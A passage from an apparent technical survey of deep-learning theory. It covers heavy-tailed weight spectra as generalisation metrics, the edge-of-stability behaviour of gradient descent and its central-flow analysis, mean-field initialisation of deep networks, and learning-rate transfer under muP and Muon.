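On the older weights, α̂ did no better than the sum of squared weights, and the correlation for α alone had the wrong sign. On the current weights, the correlation for α̂ also had the wrong sign. The groups contain different architectures, but the ResNets appear in the first two columns. Their correlation for α̂ weakened from −1.00 to −0.20 with the newer weights, which suggests that the original success depended partly on how those networks were trained. Wilson and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning has over-regularised the newer weights.

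Some of the groups are also very small. DenseNet, for example, has four versions in the standard collection, and a meaningless metric would rank four models perfectly by chance one time in 24.

More fundamentally, a heavy tail does not have to contain anything useful. Wang and colleagues produced one by drawing the starting weights from a heavy-tailed distribution. They also show a trained network that had a heavy-tailed weight matrix but predicted worse than guessing the average. When the target depended on five hidden directions, a heavy-tailed network trained with Adam did well because the 100 largest directions in its weights lined up closely with those five. This alignment with the task cannot be measured from the spectrum alone.

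### A new explanation for an older claim

Wilson and colleagues approach the problem through Bayesian statistics. They ask how well the features in a network's last hidden layer would explain the training labels, averaged over all possible final-layer weights. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this quantity, so lower is better. If the final layer fits the labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, the free energy depends on the final weight matrix alone, apart from terms shared by all models trained on the same data. With the natural choice of its one free parameter, it equals

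constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

For the eigenvalues 1 and 1, the ratio of the means is 1. For 1.6 and 0.4, it is 1/0.8 = 1.25. So this formula favours an even spectrum, which is surprising in a paper about the benefits of heavy tails. Part of the explanation is that by "heavy" the authors mean something weaker than a power law. The distribution they fit to the spectra eventually falls off exponentially, and they prove that it has an optimal heaviness, beyond which the free energy rises again.

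The free energy had a correlation of −0.71 with accuracy for current convolutional networks, but it failed for networks with dropout and for vision transformers. Its correlations with benchmark scores were −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, correlations at least this negative would occur by chance about 9% and 5% of the time, respectively. Model size could also explain these correlations, since larger models in such families usually score higher, so a useful spectral metric should predict scores better than the number of weights does.

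### What are these spectra good for?

One proposed use is pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. If the bulk is noise, one could delete every singular value below the bulk's upper edge. In 2023, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow tried a related method. They removed small singular values and reduced the large ones, because noise inflates large singular values, as in the example above, where it raised a strength of 1 to 1.58. This markedly improved networks trained on partly wrong labels.

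Later work by the same group shows why this is unsafe as a general rule. Staats and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. Accuracy fell only to 50% in the ordinary network, but to 10% in the frozen one, which is no better than random guessing. The frozen layers were pure noise by any spectral test, but the later layers had learned to use the particular outputs of that noise. A matrix that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law has probably changed little in training, but the network may still depend on it.

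A more modest use of α is to compare layers within one network, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different models. Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave higher learning rates to layers with a larger α, which are undertrained according to the theory, and reported better results than with ordinary SGD. Lu and colleagues (2024) pruned such layers more heavily than others, and removed 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights while keeping what they considered a reasonable ability to predict text. These methods need α only to rank the layers usefully, so they can work even if α = 2 has no special meaning. These results don't show that α is a better guide than every simpler measure.

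The most ambitious use of α is to detect overfitting without test data, by looking for layers where α is below 2. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits for up to ten million steps. The network grokked, and much later its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. An α below 2 accompanied the collapse, but the total size of the weights did not reveal it. The result is promising, but it comes from a small network trained far longer than usual.

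Wilson and colleagues found that the free energy closely followed the test error of a ResNet50 as the model overfitted, with a correlation of 0.927 for its final layer on CIFAR-100. However, they set the free parameter using the point in training where the test error was lowest, which requires test data. When they set it from the current weights instead, the correlation was very poor. For Pythia models, both methods gave correlations above 0.96 during training. But a language model's test error mostly falls as training continues, so any quantity that changes steadily will correlate well with it.

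They also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, so nothing the network learned could help it classify new images. Their heavy-tailed distribution still fitted the spectrum very well, and the spectrum alone gave no sign that the labels were random.

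## What does stability analysis show about gradient descent?

The previous section described trained weights by their singular values. Whether gradient descent reaches those weights depends on the spectrum of the Hessian, because the curvature of the loss limits its step size. Mathematicians derived this limit for bowl-shaped losses long before deep learning. Neural networks often train at the limit or slightly beyond it, where the classical theory predicts that training should fail.

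### The limit on a quadratic loss

Take a single weight w with the loss ½λw². The minimum is at 0, the curvature is λ everywhere, and the slope at w is λw. One step of gradient descent therefore changes w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The same kind of factor set the learning speeds of fast and slow waves. The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, so the curvature must be below 2/η.

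With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the curvature limit for stability is 2/η = 200. If the curvature is 190, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other and lands a little closer each time. After 50 steps, the error is about 200 times smaller. If the curvature is 210, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is about 117 times larger.

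With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian has its own factor. A curvature of 210 in one direction is enough to make training diverge, even if the loss is nearly flat in every other direction. The limit therefore applies to the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness. Textbooks advise a learning rate below 2/sharpness, and preferably near 1/sharpness. A rate below 2/sharpness guarantees that every step lowers the loss, as long as the sharpness stays below 2/(learning rate) during training.

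A negative eigenvalue makes gradient descent diverge along its eigenvector at any learning rate. If the curvature is −1, each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 + η, which exceeds 1 for any positive η, so a smaller learning rate only slows the divergence.

### The Hessian of a trained network

Sagun and colleagues reported in 2016 and 2017 that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues in a trained network form a bulk near zero, while a few outliers are much larger. Later work by Papyan and by Ghorbani and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks. In a classifier, the number of outliers is often close to the number of classes.

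For example, suppose the last layer has four weights, one output and a squared loss. Half of the examples are from one class and produce the activations (3, 0, 0, 0), and the other half are from a second class and produce (0, 3, 0, 0). The Hessian for these weights has the eigenvalues 4.5, 4.5, 0 and 0. Each class contributes one outlier because its examples all curve the loss in the same direction.

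Many of the eigenvalues near zero come from changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. For example, if you double the weights entering a ReLU unit and halve those leaving it, the output stays the same. Huang and Deng attribute much of the bulk to such symmetries. They also cite evidence that the steps of SGD line up with the outlier directions, where a step is most likely to be too large.

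### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness throughout training with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01.

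The sharpness climbed until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic theory predicts. About 215 steps later, the oscillations were large enough to make the loss spike. The network then recovered, whereas on a quadratic loss the oscillations would have kept growing. The sharpness stayed close to 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, although it often rose from one step to the next.

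Cohen and colleagues call the initial rise progressive sharpening and the later regime the edge of stability. They saw both in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, in a transformer trained on text, and in standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that the sharpness at the end of training was close to 2/η, and Jastrzębski and colleagues had essentially conjectured the rest of this behavior by 2020. The result is strong evidence for the classical analysis because 2/η has no free parameters.

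When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. So the higher learning rate had been preventing the sharpness from rising further.

Training with the sharpness always below the stability limit is possible but very slow. In a VGG network trained with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. To be stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps. The textbook rule of setting the learning rate to 1/sharpness at every step performed worse than a fixed rate based on the initial sharpness, because the rule shrinks the steps as the sharpness grows.

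Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it typically falls again at the end of training, when the network assigns probabilities close to 1 to its answers.

### Why doesn't training diverge?

A quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant, but in a real network the curvature changes as the weights move. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) showed that this change makes unstable training stable again.

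Their argument can be followed in a loss with two weights, x and y:

L = ½(200 + y)x² − 50y

The curvature in the x direction is 200 + y. The last term rewards a larger y, so descent raises the curvature, which imitates progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, each step of gradient descent does the following:

x becomes −(1 + 0.01y)x

y becomes y + 0.01(50 − ½x²)

While x is small, y grows by about 0.5 per step. Once y is positive, the curvature is above 200 and the swings in x grow. But x² also appears in the update for y. When the size of x passes 10, ½x² exceeds 50 and y starts to fall. The swings keep growing until the curvature drops below 200, and then they shrink. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, the two weights go through these stages:

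| Step | Curvature in x | Size of x | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.1 | Curvature rises |
| 20 | 210 | 0.25 | Swings grow slowly |
| 40 | 220 | 3.9 | Swings grow by about 20% per step |
| 46 | 221 | 12 | Curvature starts to fall |
| 54 | 198 | 41 | Swings reach their largest size |
| 61 | 170 | 8.4 | Swings shrink; curvature is about to rise again |

The term responsible is ½yx², which has a third derivative. A quadratic approximation leaves it out, so it can't predict the recovery.

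The same thing happens in a network with millions of weights. Let the weights be displaced by a distance x along the top eigenvector u, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to all the weights, and the quantities are measured at the undisplaced point. The middle term drives the swings, and it changes sign at every step because x does. The last term depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Each step moves against the gradient, so this term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and large swings make the push stronger.

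Damian and colleagues point out that the sharpness and the swings obey the equations ecologists use for prey and predators. Predators multiply when prey is plentiful, eat too much of it, and then starve. Similarly, the swings grow when the sharpness is high, which lowers the sharpness, and then they shrink. Meanwhile, gradient descent continues to reduce the loss by changing the other weights. Over time, it therefore behaves roughly as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

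The derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit and that the loss keeps pushing the sharpness up. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analysed training on one simple function and explained why it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Such proofs confirm that the mechanism is possible, but measurements are needed to check whether it accounts for the behaviour of a real network.

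### Predicting the average path

Several eigenvalues usually reach 2/η during training, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors then interact, often chaotically. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by predicting only the path with the oscillations averaged out, called the central flow.

When one eigenvalue is at the limit, averaging the gradient formula above removes the middle term, because the swings to either side cancel. The last term remains, so the averaged weights follow

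dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x², a measure of how large the swings are. The sharpness stays at 2/η, so the swings must be just large enough to cancel its upward drift. Only one value of σ² does this:

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|²

The dot product multiplies the two slopes entry by entry and adds the results. In the two-weight example, σ² is 100, which corresponds to swings of size 10, the size at which y neither rises nor falls.

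Cohen and colleagues tested the method on several architectures, including a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value around step 3,600. The path for infinitely small steps matched the real weights until around step 2,900 and then drifted away from them. The central flow stayed close to the weights and also predicted the size of the swings in each direction and the smoothed loss curve. Tracking the weights this way is a demanding test because small errors in a predicted path can add up over thousands of steps.

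The loss on the central flow never rises, even when the measured loss jumps around. The measured loss is higher because the swings carry the weights up the sides of the valley. A larger learning rate moves the weights faster but restricts them to regions with lower sharpness, so two learning rates can lead to different networks as well as different training times.

The derivation of the central flow is informal. Its predictions get worse at large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and this happens more often with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The method also covers only full-batch training, and nobody has yet derived a central flow for the small random batches that engineers use in practice.

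### Momentum and Adam

Most engineers use modified forms of gradient descent. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, and a variant called Nesterov momentum measures the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. Adam also uses momentum, and it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Adam's stability depends on the curvature after this rescaling.

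Each method has its own limit. The examples below use η = 0.01, a momentum of 0.9 and, for Adam, a weight decay γ of 0.1:

| Method | Largest stable curvature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| With momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| With Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |
| Adam (rescaled curvature) | (2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β) | 3,798 |

Adam's curvature limit is high because it averages recent gradients. When the weights swing back and forth, the gradient reverses at every step, so most of it cancels in the average. With a momentum of 0.9, only 1/19 of the gradient reaches the weights, so the curvature can be about 19 times larger before the swings grow. Cohen and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that the sharpness rises to the limits for both kinds of momentum and levels off there.

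In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues also examined RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. In a simplified version with one step size for all weights, the swings make the gradients larger, which shrinks the step until the swings stop growing. On average, the step settles at 2/sharpness, the largest stable value, although the method never computes the curvature. The swings also push the weights towards lower sharpness, where larger steps are possible. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the equations but kept the step-size rule, training was slower in the long run. A higher learning rate can therefore slow training at first and speed it up later.

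### Small batches

With small random batches, the sharpness usually stays below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. This is partly because each batch has its own curvature. Suppose that η = 0.01, and that half the batches have curvature 0 and half have curvature 300. The average curvature is 150, which is below the limit of 200. But a step on the first kind of batch leaves the error unchanged, while a step on the second multiplies it by −2, so the size of the error roughly doubles every two steps.

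Andreyev and Beneventano proposed a replacement in 2024 called batch sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. They found that it stays around 2/η, mostly in tests with plain SGD on small image datasets. This suggests that some version of the limit still holds, but language models train with Adam on far more varied data.

### What happens in language models?

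The sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of computation to measure. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute called critical sharpness, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss to find. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next training update would raise the loss.

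The critical sharpness can be very different from the true sharpness. For gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the squared gradient lies along each eigenvector. If 1% lies along a direction with curvature 200 and the rest along directions with curvature 1, the critical sharpness is about 3, while the true sharpness is 200. One large step would lower the loss, even though repeated steps of that size would diverge.

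Kalra and colleagues first compared the two measures in small GPT-style models trained with Adam. Engineers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which is called warm-up, then hold it steady and finally lower it. The true sharpness, rescaled for Adam, fell during warm-up as the rising learning rate lowered the limit, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness showed the same trends but stayed somewhat below the limit while the learning rate was constant.

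The stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, suggests one reason why learning-rate warm-up helps. If a network starts with a sharpness of 500, plain gradient descent with η = 0.01 is unstable from the first step. Training may diverge, or it may jump to a flatter region and recover, which Lewkowycz and colleagues named a catapult in 2020. Starting at η = 0.001 raises the limit to 2,000, and the sharpness can then fall gradually as the learning rate increases.

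Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training. The learning rate was falling during that time, so the limit was rising too, which fits what happens in small networks. But critical sharpness also rises if the training steps line up better with the sharp directions, so the measurement does not show how much the curvature grew. A rise alone also does not show that the model was at its limit.

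The same measurement can help with fine-tuning, since it can also find how large a step on new data can be before the loss on old data rises. Kalra and colleagues used it to estimate that, when mathematics is mixed with the original training text, about 70% original text would allow the largest safe learning rate. In actual training runs, about 60% gave the best compromise between improving at mathematics and keeping general knowledge. For mathematics alone, it was better to use little of the original text and a high learning rate.

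Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the limit more directly in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined over 3,000 saved versions of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights, from more than 100 training runs. For each version, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation remained stable at the learning rate in use but diverged at a rate 20% higher, while real training remained stable at both.

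Many of the models were at the edge in this sense, but training left the edge when the learning rate dropped, and after a large enough drop it did not return. At small batch sizes, the simulation was stable at every learning rate tested. The batch size at which the edge appeared was larger for datasets where large batches still trained well, but that relation rests on five datasets and needs more testing. With a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulation diverged at about a tenth of the rate used in training. Real training did not diverge, but its final loss was higher than at moderate rates.

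Cai and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues throughout the training of language models. After warm-up, the most negative was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. But even a small negative eigenvalue makes the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate, whereas lowering the learning rate can prevent the divergence caused by a large positive one. Cai and colleagues had to cancel the effect of the negative eigenvalues before they could look for the edge of stability.

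Growing swings caused the loss spike in the small tanh network, and they may also cause the sudden spikes that sometimes disrupt the training of large models. But an unusual batch of data could also produce a spike in a large model, so blaming growing swings would require checking whether the sharpness had crossed its limit just beforehand.

### Why does sharpness rise in the first place?

Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, and compare such laws to those of Kepler and Ohm. The comparison is fair, because researchers can explain why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η much better than why it rises in the first place. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why it rises. Damian and colleagues assumed that it does, and in a later paper Cohen and colleagues still called the rise theoretically unexplained.

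A tiny network suggests why sharpness can rise during training. Its output is w₁w₂, its target is 4, and it is trained with the squared loss. If both weights start at 1, the sharpness starts at 3, dips briefly to 2, and then rises to 8 as both weights grow to 2 to fit the target. It rises because each weight's effect on the output is multiplied by the other weight, so as the weights grow, the same small change in either one alters the output more. Sharpness often dips early in the training of real networks too.

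This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why the sharpness of a VGG network grows more than 300-fold, or why the rise depends on width, depth and the difficulty of the task. Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that sharpening occurs in a two-layer network, but there is no comparable result for realistic networks.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that each model has a level at which its sharpness would stabilise, and that sharpening occurs only if this level is above the starting sharpness and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase. This condition would help predict which networks reach the edge of stability, but it would not explain what sets the level or why it is so often far above the starting sharpness.

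## How should a network's weights and learning rate be set as it grows?

The stability limit on the learning rate depends on the network's sharpness, but nobody knows how sharp a network will become before training it. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trying several, which is affordable for a small model but far too expensive for the largest ones. They must also choose the size of the random starting weights, and a size that works for ten layers can fail for a hundred. Mean-field theory determines the right size for simple networks, and an extension of it gives a rule for copying the learning rate from a narrow model to a wide one. Many developers of language models use this rule, although researchers disagree about why it works.

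### Signals in a deep random network

In a layer of width n, each unit computes a weighted sum of n activations. Suppose the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n. The variance of the sum is then σ_w² times the average squared activation. Because the sum has many independent terms, its distribution is close to a bell curve, and it becomes exactly one in the mean-field limit of infinite width. A single number, the variance q, then describes the whole layer. If the biases have variance σ_b², the next layer has

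q_{l+1} = σ_w² · (average of φ(z)²) + σ_b²

where z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance q_l.

The ReLU sets half of the values to zero, which halves the average square. Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies the variance by σ_w²/2. If σ_w² is 1.8, the factor is 0.9, and about 0.003% of the variance remains after 100 layers. If σ_w² is 2.2, the factor is 1.1, and the variance grows about 14,000-fold. The variance stays constant only if σ_w² is 2. Kaiming He and colleagues derived this value in 2015, and it is still a common choice for ReLU networks.

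A network must also keep different inputs apart. Ben Poole and colleagues studied this in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) by following two inputs through the same random layers. If a unit receives z for one input and z + d for the other, its activations differ by about φ′(z)d, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared distance between two very similar inputs by

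χ = σ_w² · (average of φ′(z)²)

When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and similar inputs become indistinguishable with depth. When χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, and nearly identical inputs drift apart. The boundary, χ = 1, is often called the edge of chaos. The calculation closely resembles the one that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers made for randomly connected networks in 1988, with layers in place of time. In the chaotic phase, a simple curve of inputs becomes exponentially longer and more tangled with depth, which lets a deep network represent very complicated functions.

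Schoenholz and colleagues showed in 2017 that χ is also the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared gradient on its way back through the network. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one, and both make training harder. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a typical distance of −1/ln χ layers, which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. When they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, training succeeded only up to a few multiples of this kind of depth, as the theory had predicted from the starting weights alone.

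Even at the boundary, differences between inputs can fade with depth. In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and about 0.996 after 100. Combette and colleagues show that, among smooth, bounded nonlinearities, correlations stay informative at any depth only if the nonlinearity has no curvature at zero, as with tanh.

### Ten thousand layers

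Setting χ to 1 keeps the average squared gradient steady, but the gradient can still grow or shrink in particular directions. In a linear network with square layers and independent Gaussian weights, the singular values of one layer range from 0 to 2, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. For the product of 100 such layers, the largest singular value is about 16.5, and most of the others are close to zero because the average squared singular value is still 1. A gradient passing back through these layers grows along a few directions and nearly disappears along the rest.

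Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all the singular values of the network's Jacobian are close to 1. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues suggested achieving it by initializing the weights as random orthogonal matrices. These matrices preserve the length of every input, so all their singular values are exactly 1, and so are those of their product. ReLU prevents dynamical isometry by setting half of the units to zero. A tanh network can come close to it because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs.

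Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested the theory by training convolutional networks with up to 10,000 tanh layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without normalisation or skip connections. They initialised every filter to zero except at its centre, where they placed an orthogonal matrix, and set the variances to their critical values. The variances had to be set precisely, because if χ were 0.99 instead of 1, the squared gradient would shrink by a factor of about 10⁴⁴ over 10,000 layers.

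Extra depth stopped improving test accuracy somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and normalisation probably make networks better, not just easier to train.

Combette and colleagues have since proved that dynamical isometry is impossible at infinite depth for the networks they study, even with orthogonal weights. At the critical point, the signal in a tanh network slowly shrinks, and the average squared singular value falls roughly as 1/depth. This is much slower than exponential decay, which may be why the 10,000-layer networks could train. They also found that Gaussian weights cause random fluctuations that grow with the ratio of depth to width, and that orthogonal weights remove the largest of these. With Gaussian weights, the infinite-width theory therefore becomes less reliable as a network gets deeper relative to its width.

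### Residual connections, normalisation and transformers

Most engineers trained very deep networks by changing the architecture. In a residual network, each block computes x + f(x), so its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of f. The identity term passes the gradient back without shrinking it.

The signal can still explode in a residual network, where each block adds f(x) to its input x. If f(x) has the same variance as x and is uncorrelated with it, each block doubles the variance, which grows about 10³⁰-fold over 100 blocks. If a normalisation step instead rescales the input to f so that f(x) always has variance 1, each block adds only 1, and an initial variance of 1 becomes 101 after 100 blocks. Later blocks then change the signal by a smaller and smaller fraction, so at the start of training a deep network behaves much like a shallow one. In 2020, De and Smith used this effect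 to explain why batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its average and variance over a batch, helps residual networks reach such depths. In networks without residual connections, batch normalisation makes gradients explode with depth, as Yang and colleagues showed in 2019. Together, residual connections and batch normalisation made the exact size of the starting weights matter much less.

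Transformers required a new analysis because attention mixes tokens from the same text, so correlations between tokens matter as well as those between separate inputs. Attention smooths out differences between tokens. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all the tokens become multiples of a single vector, so the matrix of their activations has rank one.

Noci and colleagues explained in 2022 why rank collapse hinders training. If collapse has given two tokens the same value, say 2, then any attention weights that add up to 1 give an average of 2. Changing the weights doesn't change the output, so the query and key matrices, which determine those weights, receive no gradient. They proposed dividing the output of each residual branch by the square root of the depth. In a network of 100 blocks, each block then multiplies the variance by about 1.01, and the variance grows by a factor of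 about 2.7 in total.

Cowsik and colleagues (2024) included the MLP blocks and found that transformers also have a boundary between order and chaos. On one side the tokens collapse onto a line, and on the other they spread out until all pairs are equally far apart. One can calculate before training how fast the angles between tokens and the sizes of gradients change with depth. In the paper's experiments, these two rates predicted the final test loss well, and the loss was lowest where both were zero.

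### Lazy training and feature learning

Besides depth, we need to consider how far training moves the weights, which a theory of random weights does not predict. In very wide networks, this distance depends on how the output is scaled.

Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units and output weights of about ±1, training changes only the first layer, and the output has to move by 1. If the network divides the sum over hidden units by √10,000 = 100, each activation needs to move by only 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1. If it divides by 10,000, each activation needs to move by 1. Dividing by the square root of the width therefore leads to lazy training as the width grows, with nearly fixed activations and a fixed neural tangent kernel, while dividing by the width leads to feature learning at any width.

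Lauditi and colleagues move a network between the two regimes by adjusting a multiplier on its output. Huang and Deng compare the change to symmetry breaking in physics, since the neurons begin to specialise, but they note that only some models have a sharp transition.

Lazy training is much easier to analyse and often competitive for fully connected networks. But a large model that trains lazily can't learn features, so a small model that does learn them is a poor guide to choosing the large model's settings. Greg Yang and Edward Hu therefore looked for a scaling under which every layer learns as much as possible without becoming unstable as the width increases. They called it the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

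### Why the learning rate falls with width

The rule for hidden matrices follows from counting terms in a sum. If a hidden unit receives n activations of about ±1, and its initial weights have random signs and are about 1/√n in size, the n products mostly cancel and their sum has a magnitude of about 1.

Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. The gradient is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so the direction of the change follows that activation's sign. If the same input recurs, the changes to a neuron's n incoming weights all push its weighted sum the same way, and the sum moves by about ηn. To keep this movement independent of width, η must be proportional to 1/n.

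With a learning rate of η = 0.004 at width 256, the sum moves by up to 256 × 0.004, or about 1. At width 4,096, the same learning rate would move it by up to about 16. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.00025, restores the original change. In a real batch, many examples share the update, so the change is smaller, but μP relies on the assumption that it scales with width in the same way.

Embeddings are different. The network looks up each token's embedding without summing over the width, so a change of η in the embedding changes the activations by η at any width. The full rule therefore treats the parts of a transformer differently:

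| Part | Learning rate at width 256 | Learning rate at width 4,096 | Typical size of starting weights at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.004 | 0.004 | Unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 4 times smaller |
| Output matrix | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 16 times smaller |

The standard set-up would use one learning rate for everything and start the output matrix only 4 times smaller. μP also divides attention scores by the head dimension d instead of the usual √d. The products of queries and keys have random signs at first, but training can align them, and their sum then grows in proportion to d.

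### The test on a 6.7-billion-weight model

If μP keeps the best learning rate the same at every width, engineers can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that copying fails in the standard set-up, where the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of 10 between widths 256 and 8,192. With μP, it stayed almost constant.

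The best-controlled test used a German-to-English translation model with 40 million weights. It compared tuning the model directly with tuning a version a quarter as wide and copying the settings to the full model, using the same total computation for each method. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer with μP. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

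The largest test was on GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The researchers tuned a model of width 256 with 40 million weights, using 7% of the compute needed to train the full model. The transferred settings gave a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with the original settings. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 70.8% to 73.5% without examples in the prompt, but fell from 77.1% to 74.7% with several examples.

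Two other differences make it hard to credit μP with the improvement. The new run with the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention. The μP model ran into numerical problems, so the researchers trained it with 32-bit numbers, while the baseline used 16-bit ones. The test's more useful result is that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well at this size.

It is still unclear why the best learning rate carries over so well from narrow to wide models. The narrow model predicts text much worse than the wide one, so the best rate must stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer for networks without nonlinearities. Nikhil Ghosh, Denny Wu and Alberto Bietti proposed in 2025 that the few strongest directions in the weight updates determine the best rate and stop changing at small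 widths. Lauditi and colleagues found support for a similar idea in deep linear networks, where outliers separate from the bulk of the spectrum at nearly the same time at every width under μP. The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel also grows towards the edge of stability in the same way at every width. Lauditi and colleagues say a complete theory is still missing.

### The spectral condition and Muon

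The original derivation of μP relies on difficult mathematics about infinitely wide networks. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) replaces it with a condition on the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. If typical activations have size 1, a vector of n activations has length √n. A matrix that turns n_in activations into n_out activations must therefore stretch its inputs by about √(n_out/n_in). The spectral condition requires both the weight matrix and each update to have a spectral norm of this size, which is about 1 for a square hidden matrix of any width.

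The largest singular value is the right measure of an update's size because updates are concentrated in a few directions. A gradient step on one example adds a rank-one matrix to a layer's weights, and this matrix aligns exactly with that example's activations. Yang and colleagues found that updates stayed concentrated even for large batches. In networks with layers of 300 units, the effective number of directions was below 10.

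Random starting weights, by contrast, spread their strength over all n directions. In a matrix of width 4,096 with spectral norm near 1, individual weights are typically about 1/64 in size. An update with spectral norm 1 changes each weight by 1/4,096, yet it can affect the activations as much as the starting weights do. The common claim that weights barely move in wide networks therefore applies to individual weights but not to the matrix as a whole.

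If every entry of an n-by-n Adam update has size η and the update has rank one, its spectral norm is ηn, so the learning rate η must fall as 1/n to keep the norm from growing with n.

An optimiser could instead control the spectral norm directly. Yang and colleagues considered this but thought it would take too much computation. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others including Bernstein released in 2024, does something similar with little computation. It takes the running average of the gradients for a hidden matrix and sets all its singular values to roughly 1, leaving their directions unchanged. For example, singular values of 3 and 0.1 would both end up near 1.

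Muon uses a few matrix multiplications to bring the singular values of each weight update close to 1. The simplest version first scales the update matrix X down so that no singular value is above 1, then repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. Each step turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Muon uses a faster but less exact formula. The resulting update has a spectral norm near 1 at any width, so the learning rate for square hidden matrices should not need to change as the network gets wider.

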